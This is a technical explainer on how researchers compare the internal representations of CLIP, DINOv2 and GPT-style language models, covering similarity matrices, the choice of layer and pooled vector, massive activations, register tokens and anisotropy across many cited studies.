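# Comparing the internal representations of CLIP, DINOv2 and GPT-style models

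## The three kinds of model and what is compared

CLIP, DINOv2 and GPT-style language models are neural networks that turn an image or a piece of text into lists of numbers. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021 and trained it on images paired with captions. Meta published DINOv2 in 2023 and trained it on images alone. GPT-style models, the family behind ChatGPT, learn from text by predicting what comes next. A network's internal representations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers have done a lot of work comparing these representations across the three families.

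One reason to compare these models is practical. Engineers build systems that handle both pictures and text by connecting an image encoder (a network that turns an image into one or more vectors) to a language model, and they want to know in advance which encoder will fit. Another reason is to test the broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that models with different data and objectives are converging on one shared representation of reality.

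### Tokens, layers and vectors

Most of the models in these comparisons are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

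Each layer first moves information between positions, by a step called attention. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with the keys of the other positions (and its own), turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

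Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The layer adds the outputs of both steps to the incoming vector, so the vectors have the same length, called the model's width, at every layer. Each layer outputs one vector per token. From here on, "representation" means the vector of activations that a model produces for an input at a given layer.

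Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied this design to images with very few changes. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The model adds a learned vector, the class token, to the front of this sequence. The class token corresponds to no region of the image, and its state after the last layer is used to summarize the whole image. The Base version has 12 layers and a width of 768, and the Large version has 24 layers and a width of 1,024.

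### CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a learned linear map that brings their outputs to the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried something closer to a language model, training a network to predict an image's caption word for word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicts which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. They then trained the system to pick out which caption belongs to which image instead, which was four times as efficient as the baseline.

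Training runs in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Call the image vectors $u_i$ and the caption vectors $v_j$, all scaled to length one. Their product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. A learned factor $e^{t}$ multiplies each cosine to give a score $s_{ij}=e^{t}\,u_i\cdot v_j$, and the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

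$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$. The loss is contrastive because it raises the similarity of true pairs relative to false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion false pairings. At that batch size, a model that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,768).

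Because the formula contains no term that compares one image with another, the loss brings the representations of two photographs closer together only through their captions.

The 400 million pairs came from public sources on the internet. To cover many visual concepts, Radford and colleagues drew up 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They trained three vision transformers and five convolutional networks as image encoders. Convolutional networks are an older design that scans an image with small filters.

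### DINOv2

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) explain that they train without captions because captions leave out most of a picture, and a model that learns from text may never capture pixel-level detail. Without captions or labels, the training target has to come from the images themselves.

DINOv2 gets it from a pair of vision transformers, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different crop of the same photograph. A small network on top of the class token turns it into scores for a large set of nameless learned categories, called prototypes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher. The loss is

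$$L_{\text{image}}=-\sum p_t\log p_s$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. So a crop of a dog's ear and a crop of the whole dog should end up with the same prototypes. Training adjusts only the student by this loss; the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. There is an obvious way to cheat here, which is to give every image the same scores, and a step that rebalances the teacher's scores across prototypes guards against it.

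A second loss works on patches. The training procedure hides some of the patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to reproduce the teacher's scores at the hidden positions:

$$L_{\text{patch}}=-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}} p_{t,i}\log p_{s,i}$$

Oquab and colleagues tested the patch loss by removing it. The score for segmentation (assigning each pixel of a scene to an object) fell from 47.1 to 44.2, while accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell by only half a point. The patch loss seems to affect the patch tokens much more than the summary of the image.

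DINOv2's loss also includes a term that pushes each image in a batch away from its nearest neighbour, so unlike CLIP's loss, it acts directly on the distances between different images. With this term, the score for finding other pictures of the same landmark rose from 55.6 to 63.9.

DINOv2's training set has 142 million images. To build it, Oquab and colleagues collected 1.2 billion unique images from web pages, removed near-duplicates, and retrieved those that resembled images in several curated collections, usually the four nearest neighbours of each curated image. The retrieval used no text, but the curated collections include ImageNet, whose categories people chose and named, so human concepts had some influence on the training data.

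### GPT-style models

A GPT-style model assigns a probability to a text, one token at a time. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives the usual decomposition:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, $-\sum_i\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, so each token in the training text serves once as the next token to be predicted.

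A GPT-style model learns to predict the next token, so the vector at each position must carry no information about later tokens, or the network could copy the answer. To prevent this, it uses a mask introduced by Vaswani and colleagues, which sets the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax and so gives those positions a weight of zero. The vector for "bank" is therefore the same in "the bank of the river" as in "the bank was robbed", and only the last token's vector can draw on the full sentence. A vision transformer has no such mask, so each patch's vector can draw on the whole image.

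CLIP's text encoder follows GPT-2's architecture, including its causal mask, but Radford and colleagues trained it with the contrastive loss. They take its output from a token at the end of the caption, which can attend to all the words. GPT-style models have no equivalent vector because next-token prediction does not require a summary of the whole text.

These models vary widely in size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports training eight versions of GPT-3, from 12 layers with a width of 768 to 96 layers with a width of 12,288.

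### From vectors to a matrix of similarities

The smallest GPT-3 has the same depth and width as the Base vision transformer. Comparing their vectors number by number would still make no sense, because the fifth coordinate in one has nothing to do with the fifth coordinate in the other. This is true even of two runs of the same training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe a finding by Moschella and colleagues that the coordinates change from run to run while the angles between the items' vectors persist.

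So researchers compare the angles. Take $n$ items and run them through a model of width $d_1$. The vectors form a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $d_1$ columns. Multiplying it with its own transpose gives

$$K=XX^{\top},\qquad K_{ij}=f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's vector for item $i$. This similarity matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the width was. A second model of width $d_2$ yields a matrix of the same size for the same items, and the two matrices can stand side by side. If the vectors have length one, the entries are cosines.

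A language model cannot take a photograph as input, so to compare it with a vision model, researchers give it the photograph's caption instead. Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia with their captions. Entry $(i,j)$ of the vision model's matrix holds the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, and the same entry of the language model's matrix holds the similarity of captions $i$ and $j$. This method never compares an image vector directly with a text vector. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with 70 image encoders and three small language models.

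An invented example with three items:

| Pair | Image encoder | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog, wolf | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| dog, teapot | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| wolf, teapot | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both models place the dog nearest to the wolf, but the animal closer to the teapot is different in each. Two models' alignment is the degree to which they arrange the same items alike (this is not the alignment of AI with human aims). A thousand items give 499,500 pairs to compare across the models.

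### Four things that can differ

The claim that two models "represent the world differently" is ambiguous, and results that seem to conflict are sometimes about different things.

A comparison may concern the shape of the space, meaning how widely the vectors spread and over how many directions, regardless of which item sits where. Or it may concern the arrangement of the items, meaning which lie close to which. A similarity matrix mainly records arrangement, but shape also affects it, since a few directions with a very large spread can dominate all the similarities. Yang and colleagues scored each image encoder by how far its nearest neighbours agreed with those of a language model, then checked whether the score predicted how well the two performed when combined. The rank correlation was 0.19, and it rose to 0.78 after they evened out the spread of the directions in both spaces.

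Models may also differ in their features, the single units or directions that respond to something recognisable, such as a wheel or printed text. The similarity matrix does not show these differences, because rotating a whole space changes its coordinates but leaves every entry of $K$ the same. Two models could therefore have the same matrix without having a single unit in common. In practice, models do share some units. Huh and colleagues cite the "Rosetta Neurons" of Dravid and colleagues, which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

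Finally, the layers may build up a representation in a different order. Lu and colleagues cite a comparison of networks trained with and without labels, in which the middle layers were strikingly similar but the final layers diverged. Another group compared convolutional networks with vision transformers and found that the early layers differed but the later ones converged. Comparing only the last layers would have missed the similarity in the first study and the difference in the second.

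### Released models, and what stands in for what

A difference between the released CLIP and DINOv2 models can't simply be attributed to language, because the models also differ in training data and size. CLIP was trained on 400 million images from a keyword search, while DINOv2 was trained on 142 million that resembled curated photographs. The largest vision transformer in the original CLIP release has a width of 1,024, while the largest DINOv2 has a width of 1,536 and 1.1 billion parameters. Oquab and colleagues also trained the smaller DINOv2 models to imitate the largest one, so the models of different sizes are not independent of each other. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the gap in data between CLIP and the original DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, at up to a factor of 100, so they trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same images.

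The successors to CLIP and DINOv2 mix their training methods, so a difference between SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 is even weaker evidence about language than a difference between CLIP and DINOv2. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a descendant of CLIP from Google DeepMind, trained on a collection of 10 billion images to judge separately whether each image-text pairing in a batch is a match. Its training also includes caption prediction and, for the last fifth of the run, DINO-style learning with a student, a teacher and hidden patches. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with up to 7 billion parameters that was trained on images alone and then aligned with text. Its training adds a loss called Gram anchoring, which uses a similarity matrix of the kind defined above, computed between patches, to stop the patch vectors from degrading over a long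 run. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a single encoder trained to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and a segmentation model at once.

Reading a language model's activations requires its weights, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish. Researchers therefore use open-weight models such as Llama, Pythia, Qwen and BLOOM, which share the next-token objective and the causal mask. These models are often small. The three that Yang and colleagues tested have between 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as the largest GPT-3. Findings from them may not apply to the largest closed models, and nobody outside the companies that own those models can check directly.

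## Choosing the inputs, the layer and the vector to compare

A similarity matrix needs one vector per item, but a transformer produces thousands. A 24-layer vision transformer that splits a photograph into 256 patches computes 257 vectors per layer, including one for the class token, or 6,168 in total. Researchers have to choose one of these vectors or combine several, as well as choose the images and texts. Some of these decisions change the final score as much as replacing one language model with another.

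### Images, captions and pairs

CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2 can process the same pictures, so comparing them requires only a set of photographs. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 images from Places-365, a dataset of scene photographs.

Comparing an image encoder with a language model requires images paired with captions, and each pair counts as one item. Most pairs come from two collections. The Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset (WIT) has images from Wikipedia articles with their captions, and COCO has photographs of everyday scenes, each with five captions written by people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) used 1,000 COCO images. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) used 3,200, along with 5,000 video clips that have about 20 captions each. Several captions are better than one because each mentions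 only part of a scene, and this noise lowers the score.

The score also depends on which images are in the set. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the spaces of four large vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, to match one another as closely as possible. They then ranked 1,024 Wikipedia images by how far the four models' vectors for each image remained from a consensus position. Agreement between vision and language models was up to twice as high on the images where the vision models agreed most as on those where they agreed least. Two studies of the same models may therefore report different scores simply because they used different images.

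### One vector for an image

An image is usually represented by either the class token or the mean of the patch tokens. CLIP's loss uses only the class token, so the patch tokens' states after the last layer don't affect it. DINOv2's loss trains both the class token and the patch tokens, so either choice is defensible for that model.

The choice of vector matters for DINOv2. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) measured how each image's variation in brightness divides among 12 bands, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. They then used linear regression to predict those shares from a model's vectors. On ImageNet photographs, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.595 for the mean of DINOv2's last-layer patch tokens and at 0.508 for its class token. Much of a picture's coarse layout seems easier to read from the patch tokens.

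Kutlu found a larger gap between the patch mean and the class token when comparing the biggest DINOv2 with language models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the agreement of two similarity matrices from 0 to 1. On COCO, the score with Pythia-6.9B was 0.407 for the patch mean and 0.274 for the class token. Replacing Pythia-6.9B with Qwen2.5-7B while keeping the patch mean lowered the score about as much, to 0.283. Using the class token lowered the scores of all three large language models but didn't change their order. On the video clips, the gap almost disappeared (0.171 against 0.161 for Pythia-6.9B). Kutlu chose the language models' layers by their agreement with DINOv2's patch means, which may slightly favour the patch mean.

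Comparing CLIP's class token with the mean of DINOv2's patch tokens would mix differences between the models with differences in pooling, the step that reduces many token vectors to one. Kitessa and Zhao's middle-layer figures have this problem because they are based on this comparison.

### One vector for a text

A next-token model doesn't produce a single vector for a whole sentence. The last token's vector can draw on the whole caption, but it is trained to predict the next token. After "A dog runs along the beach." the next token may well be a line break, as it may be after a caption about a kitchen. The last-token vectors of the two captions could then be close together even though the captions share no content.

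Huh and colleagues tried the last token's vector and found no strong sign of alignment with vision models, so they averaged the vectors of all tokens instead. Averaging has become standard in this kind of comparison, but the mean is a crude summary because most of the token vectors reflect only part of the caption.

Another approach is to use a prompt whose next token should express the text's meaning. Huh and colleagues put each caption in a prompt that stopped just before naming what the image showed, and took the last token's vector. This produced trends similar to those from averaging, but slightly lower scores. Researchers who build sentence vectors from untuned language models use similar prompts, such as ones that ask for the meaning of a text in one word.

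Sentence encoders avoid the problem because their developers train them to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. In Kutlu's test, MiniLM-L6, a sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters, scored 0.517 with DINOv2 on COCO, higher than any of the 7-billion-parameter models. Much of this lead came from giving similar vectors to different captions of the same scene. A sentence encoder's result also reflects its contrastive training, so it doesn't show what next-token prediction produces by itself.

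### CLIP before and after its projection

"CLIP's representation of an image" can mean at least two vectors. In CLIP ViT-L/14 (the Large vision transformer with patches 14 pixels wide), one is the class token after 24 layers (many papers call them blocks), a vector of 1,024 numbers. Another is the 768-number vector that a learned matrix $W$ produces by projecting the first into the space that images share with captions. DINOv2 has no projection into a space shared with text.

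If the rows of $Z$ are the 1,024-number vectors of a set of images, the two similarity matrices are

$$K_{\text{before}}=ZZ^{\top},\qquad K_{\text{after}}=ZWW^{\top}Z^{\top}$$

The inner products before and after projection would be equal for every pair of images only if $WW^{\top}$ were the identity matrix. It can't be, because $W$ has only 768 columns and so the projection removes at least 256 of the 1,024 dimensions. If two images have vectors that differ only along those dimensions, their projected vectors are identical. The matrix can also stretch some of the remaining directions and shrink others, changing which images are neighbours.

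The effect of the projection depends on what is being measured. In Kitessa and Zhao's test of coarse and fine image structure, the average correlation was 0.520 before the projection and 0.518 after it, a change that a random projection of the same size would explain.

Using the projected vectors had a far larger effect on the match with text. Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, shuffled a set of captions and looked for the order in which the captions' similarity matrix agreed best with the images' matrix. This method matched 28 percent of the captions to the right image with vectors from late layers of CLIP's two encoders, and 79 percent with the projected vectors. Projecting only the images raised the figure from 28 to 30 percent, while projecting only the captions raised it to 72 percent, so most of the gain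 came from the text side.

Two studies may reach opposite conclusions about whether CLIP's image and text encoders arrange items very similarly, and both may be right because they used different vectors. Anyone comparing CLIP with DINOv2 should state which CLIP vector they used.

### Which layer

The last layer, which people often take by default, is usually a poor choice for language models if the vectors are meant to capture what a text is about. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

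This is probably because the last layers turn the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token, and information that doesn't help with that prediction can fade. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on the task of judging how close two sentences are in meaning. The last layer was consistently worse than the best one, but in these models the best was usually the second-to-last or close to it. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) recommends using a validation set to choose the layer.

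Models fine-tuned to output embeddings (vectors meant for search and comparison) behave differently, as one would expect if the loss is what matters. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) compares token vectors taken from different layers. For jina-embeddings-v4, the last layer was best by more than 2.5 points. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, layer 20 of 28 beat the last layer by only 0.06 points.

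The best layer also depends on the task in image encoders. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained a large image encoder with a contrastive loss like CLIP's and tested each layer. Some intermediate layers came close to DINOv2 on spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth, but performance fell steeply towards the output. They attribute this drop to the last layers assembling the single global vector that the contrastive loss needs, which took about six layers in their ViT-L/14 version. The largest DINOv2's performance on tasks that involve reading text in images also peaks in the middle of the network and then drops significantly.

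Skean and colleagues found that DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rises all the way to the last layer, which seems to contradict this. But the ImageNet task, classifying photographs by their main object, is close to what DINOv2's training rewards, and Bolya and colleagues found a smaller late decline on tasks close to a model's training. Skean and colleagues also tested an image model trained to predict the next patch, and its performance peaked at an intermediate layer, as it does in language models. They conclude that autoregression (predicting each element from the earlier ones) causes the pattern. It can't be the only cause, because some intermediate layers also outperformed the last in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using context on both sides.

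The most useful layer for a task need not be the one that agrees best with another model. A study by He and colleagues used linear regression to predict language models' vectors from DINOv2's, and the reverse, at every pair of layers. Agreement was low in the early layers and rose through the middle and late ones. Depth mattered more on the image side. Early language layers could predict late DINOv2 layers, while early DINOv2 layers predicted no language layer well. Maniparambil and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they paired DINOv2 with a sentence encoder. Matching accuracy rose from about 1 to 67 percent as they moved from early to late DINOv2 layers, but only from 45 to 67 percent as they moved through the text layers.

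Kutlu tested seven depths in each language model and chose the one with the highest agreement with DINOv2 on 800 images reserved for this step. For all 14 next-token models, this was the last layer. However, correcting the scores for caption noise before choosing would have changed the layer for nine of the 16 language models in the study. For BLOOM-7B1, the choice would have moved from layer 30 to layer 26. Avoiding the last layer is sound advice for many text tasks, but it doesn't necessarily apply to comparisons between models.

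### Extreme values and register tokens

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations in transformers are as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text, so they carry almost no information about it. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting them to zero severely damages the model, while replacing them with their average does little harm. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced their emergence to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network, at a position fixed for each model.

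Such a value can swamp a similarity matrix. Suppose two captions have vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2, and both vectors gain one more coordinate with the value 100. Their cosine becomes

$$\frac{20+100^2}{100+100^2}\approx 0.992$$

A pair of captions that started at 0.8 ends up at 0.998. A clear difference in meaning has shrunk to 0.006.

Subtracting the average vector removes the extra value completely only if it is the same for every caption. Averaging over tokens makes it vary with caption length, because a value $v$ that occurs only at the first of $n$ tokens contributes $v/n$ to the mean. The contribution is twice as large for a caption of 10 tokens as for one of 20, so the coordinate mostly reflects the caption's length.

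In vision transformers, the outliers are whole tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that DINOv2 has artifacts that its predecessor, DINO, doesn't. According to the summary of their figures in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), every token vector in DINO had a length below 100, while some in DINOv2 exceeded 150. The long vectors tend to occur at background patches that look like their surroundings. They were worse than ordinary patch tokens for reconstructing the image, but better for tasks that depend on the image as a whole. The network appears to reuse patches with little local detail to store global information. Because their vectors are so long, these tokens have a disproportionate effect on the mean over patches.

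Darcet and colleagues addressed the outliers by retraining the model with register tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The registers can hold the global information, leaving the patches for local content, and users normally discard them at the output. Meta offers DINOv2 with and without registers, so anyone comparing models should state which version they used. Retraining may not be necessary, because *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to remove the outliers by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

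The number of outliers depends on how they are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines them as the longest 2 percent of token vectors. By this definition every model has outliers, even one whose token vectors are all similar in length.

Researchers who use an ordinary model can reduce the effect of huge values after extracting the vectors. Clipping lowers every value above a threshold to the threshold. Scaling each vector to length one stops items with long vectors from dominating, but it doesn't help against one huge coordinate shared by all items, as the example with the cosines shows, so clipping has to come before scaling. As an alternative, He and colleagues standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives all coordinates the same spread, but it also magnifies those that hardly vary and may contain mostly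 noise.

### A full recipe

Studies of image encoders and language models combine these choices in different ways:

| Study | Items | Image vector | Text vector | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huh and colleagues | 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | Class token | Mean over tokens | Best-scoring pair |
| He and colleagues | 1,000 COCO images | Class token | Mean over tokens | Second-to-last in both, plus a sweep of all layers |
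| Hosseini and colleagues | 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | Class token | Mean over tokens | Second-to-last for images, best-scoring for text |
| Kutlu | 3,200 COCO images and 5,000 video clips | Mean of patch tokens | Mean over tokens | Last for images, best-scoring on separate images for text |

The method used by Huh and colleagues has been the most influential. These are the steps for comparing the largest DINOv2 model with BLOOM-7B1.

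1. Take 1,024 images from WIT with their captions, and keep both in the same order.
2. Run the images through DINOv2 and save the class token after each of its 40 layers. This gives 40 tables, each with 1,024 rows and 1,536 columns.
3. Run the captions through BLOOM and average the token vectors at each of its 30 layers. This gives 30 tables with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns.
4. Clip the values above the 95th percentile. This affects about one value in 20, far more than the few massive activations, so it flattens some ordinary variation too.
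5. Scale every row to length one.
6. Choose one image table $X$ and one text table $Y$, and compute $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$.

There are 1,200 ways to choose the two tables in the last step. Huh and colleagues scored every pair of layers, and a version that joins the layers together, and reported the maximum, which inflates the result somewhat. For each choice, $K$ and $L$ both have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns of cosines. They cover 523,776 distinct pairs of items, each with one similarity computed from DINOv2's vectors and one from BLOOM's.

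## The shape of each representation space

A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two captions means little by itself, because in some models unrelated captions also have a similarity of 0.9. Researchers therefore look at how each model's vectors are distributed in its space before comparing the spaces of different models.

### Anisotropy

Vectors are anisotropic if they crowd into a narrow cone instead of pointing evenly in all directions. The usual measure is the average cosine over all pairs of $n$ vectors:

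$$s=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

For random directions, $s$ is close to zero, and in 768 dimensions the cosines between individual pairs have a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares transformers for several kinds of data with this baseline and reports average cosines that random directions would almost never produce.

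A high average cosine similarity often comes from an offset that all the vectors share, which can hide large differences between them. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) all have pairwise cosines of about 0.98 or 0.99. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0, 0), leaves two of the six pairs pointing in opposite directions (cosine −1) and the other four at right angles (cosine 0).

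For a large set of unit vectors, $s$ is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. An average cosine of 0.96 therefore means that 96 percent of the squared length is the same for every item, and only the remaining 4 percent distinguishes the items.

### Variance and dimension

Once the mean is gone, the remaining spread can still be very uneven. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures this with the covariance matrix

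$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-m)(x_i-m)^{\top}$$

where $m$ is the mean vector. The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\geq\lambda_2\geq\dots$ are the variances along them. The list of eigenvalues is the variance spectrum.

Suppose one model of width five has the spectrum 90, 5, 3, 1, 1 and another has 20, 20, 20, 20, 20. Covering 98 percent of the variance takes three components for the uneven spectrum and all five for the even one. The participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_k)^2/\sum\lambda_k^2$, estimates the number of dimensions in use without a variance threshold. It is about 1.2 for the uneven spectrum and 5 for the even one.

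PCA can overstate the dimension of a curved surface. A sheet of paper rolled up like a Swiss roll extends in three dimensions, but two coordinates can locate any point on the paper, so its intrinsic dimension is two. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, mention a finding by Cai and colleagues that the inner layers of GPT-2 arrange words on a surface of this shape.

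A common way to estimate the intrinsic dimension uses each item's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_{i1}$, and to its second nearest, $r_{i2}$:

$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_i\ln(r_{i2}/r_{i1})}$$

It works because the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows like $r^d$. In a high-dimensional space there is so much room just beyond the nearest neighbour that the second is hardly farther away. With four items whose ratios are 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.08, the logarithms add up to 0.403, so the estimate is about 10. (A real estimate needs many more items.)

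The formula assumes that the items lie on a surface that is at least locally smooth. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Robinson and colleagues that token vectors often don't form a single smooth surface. A single estimate for a whole language model may therefore average over regions with quite different dimensions.

### GPT-2 and CLIP's text encoder

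CLIP's text encoder has nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, so Wolfe and Caliskan compared the two to see what the training objective changes. They took 10,000 words in context from more than 36,000 sentences and computed the average cosine similarity between their representations at each of the 12 layers. They also checked how well cosine similarity agreed with human judgements of similarity in meaning for 65 noun pairs (the RG-65 test) and 1,379 sentence pairs.

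| Measure | GPT-2 | CLIP's text encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine of word vectors, last layer | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Lowest average in any layer | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Average cosine of sentence vectors, last layer | At least 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Share of a word vector's length in its five largest coordinates, last layer | Over 97% | 39% |
| Rank correlation with people on noun pairs, best layer | 0.44 | 0.88 |
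| Rank correlation with people on sentence pairs, best layer | 0.45 | 0.73 |

The average similarity between word vectors stayed below 0.25 in every CLIP layer. CLIP's sentence vectors were almost identical at first, with an average similarity of 0.98, but spread apart layer by layer, while the average for GPT-2's sentence vectors never fell below 0.97. CLIP also did better than GPT-2 on all four of the other word tests. CLIP's results for word vectors are a little surprising, since its loss acts directly only on the vector at the end of the caption.

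GPT-2's score on the nouns depends heavily on whether a start token precedes the noun. At layer 7, the correlation was 0.44 with the token and 0.01 without it. The drop probably occurred because, without the token, the noun was in the first position, where massive activations occur.

An offset shared by all representations affects the GPT-2 and CLIP losses differently. GPT-2 scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the final representation. Leaving aside the normalisation before this step, adding the same vector to every final representation changes each token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the text. Such an offset can usefully encode how common each token is, and the next-token loss has no term that shrinks it. CLIP scales its vectors to length one before comparison, so a large offset reduces the differences between caption vectors.

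Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of contrastive training from the effect of images. CLIP's text encoder learned by telling right image-text pairs from wrong ones, so it was exposed to both. A text-only model trained with a contrastive loss would help to separate the two, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports on such models, built from Llama. The average cosine rose again towards the last layers in most of the Llama models, but not in the version with unsupervised contrastive training. Some of CLIP's advantage may therefore not come from images. The training texts also differed, with captions for CLIP and web pages for GPT-2, and CLIP's text encoder has about half as many parameters as GPT-2.

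### Newer language models

Newer language models are still strongly anisotropic. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity of random pairs at every layer of three code models. The average never fell below 0.74 in CodeLlama or 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder. In both models, the raw similarity between code and English mostly followed code length, with absolute correlations of 0.88 and 0.96.

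The cause of this anisotropy is still disputed. An older explanation is that training pushes the vectors of rare words in a common direction. But *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports similar anisotropy in character-level models, which have few rare tokens. It also reports average cosine similarities of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model tested. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) attributes it to the attention step itself.

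Attention can't be the only cause, because Mamba, which has no attention, can produce an even narrower cone. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a test of Mamba on ten sentences about unrelated topics. The model's internal states after the last token had an average cosine of 0.9999, but the means of its token outputs had an average of only 0.453, so the result depends on which vector is used.

The average cosine also doesn't measure how the rest of the variance is distributed. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured both the average cosine and this distribution in 21 language models, using sentences in ten languages. For the distribution, they counted the components that cover 98 percent of the variance at the layer where the languages mixed most.

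| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same width, 4,096, and the same average cosine. OPT's vectors share a large offset but spread over thousands of directions around it. In Qwen3, two directions dominate the variance even after the offset is removed. Massive activations are a plausible reason, since a huge value at only a few tokens adds a lot of variance along one direction.

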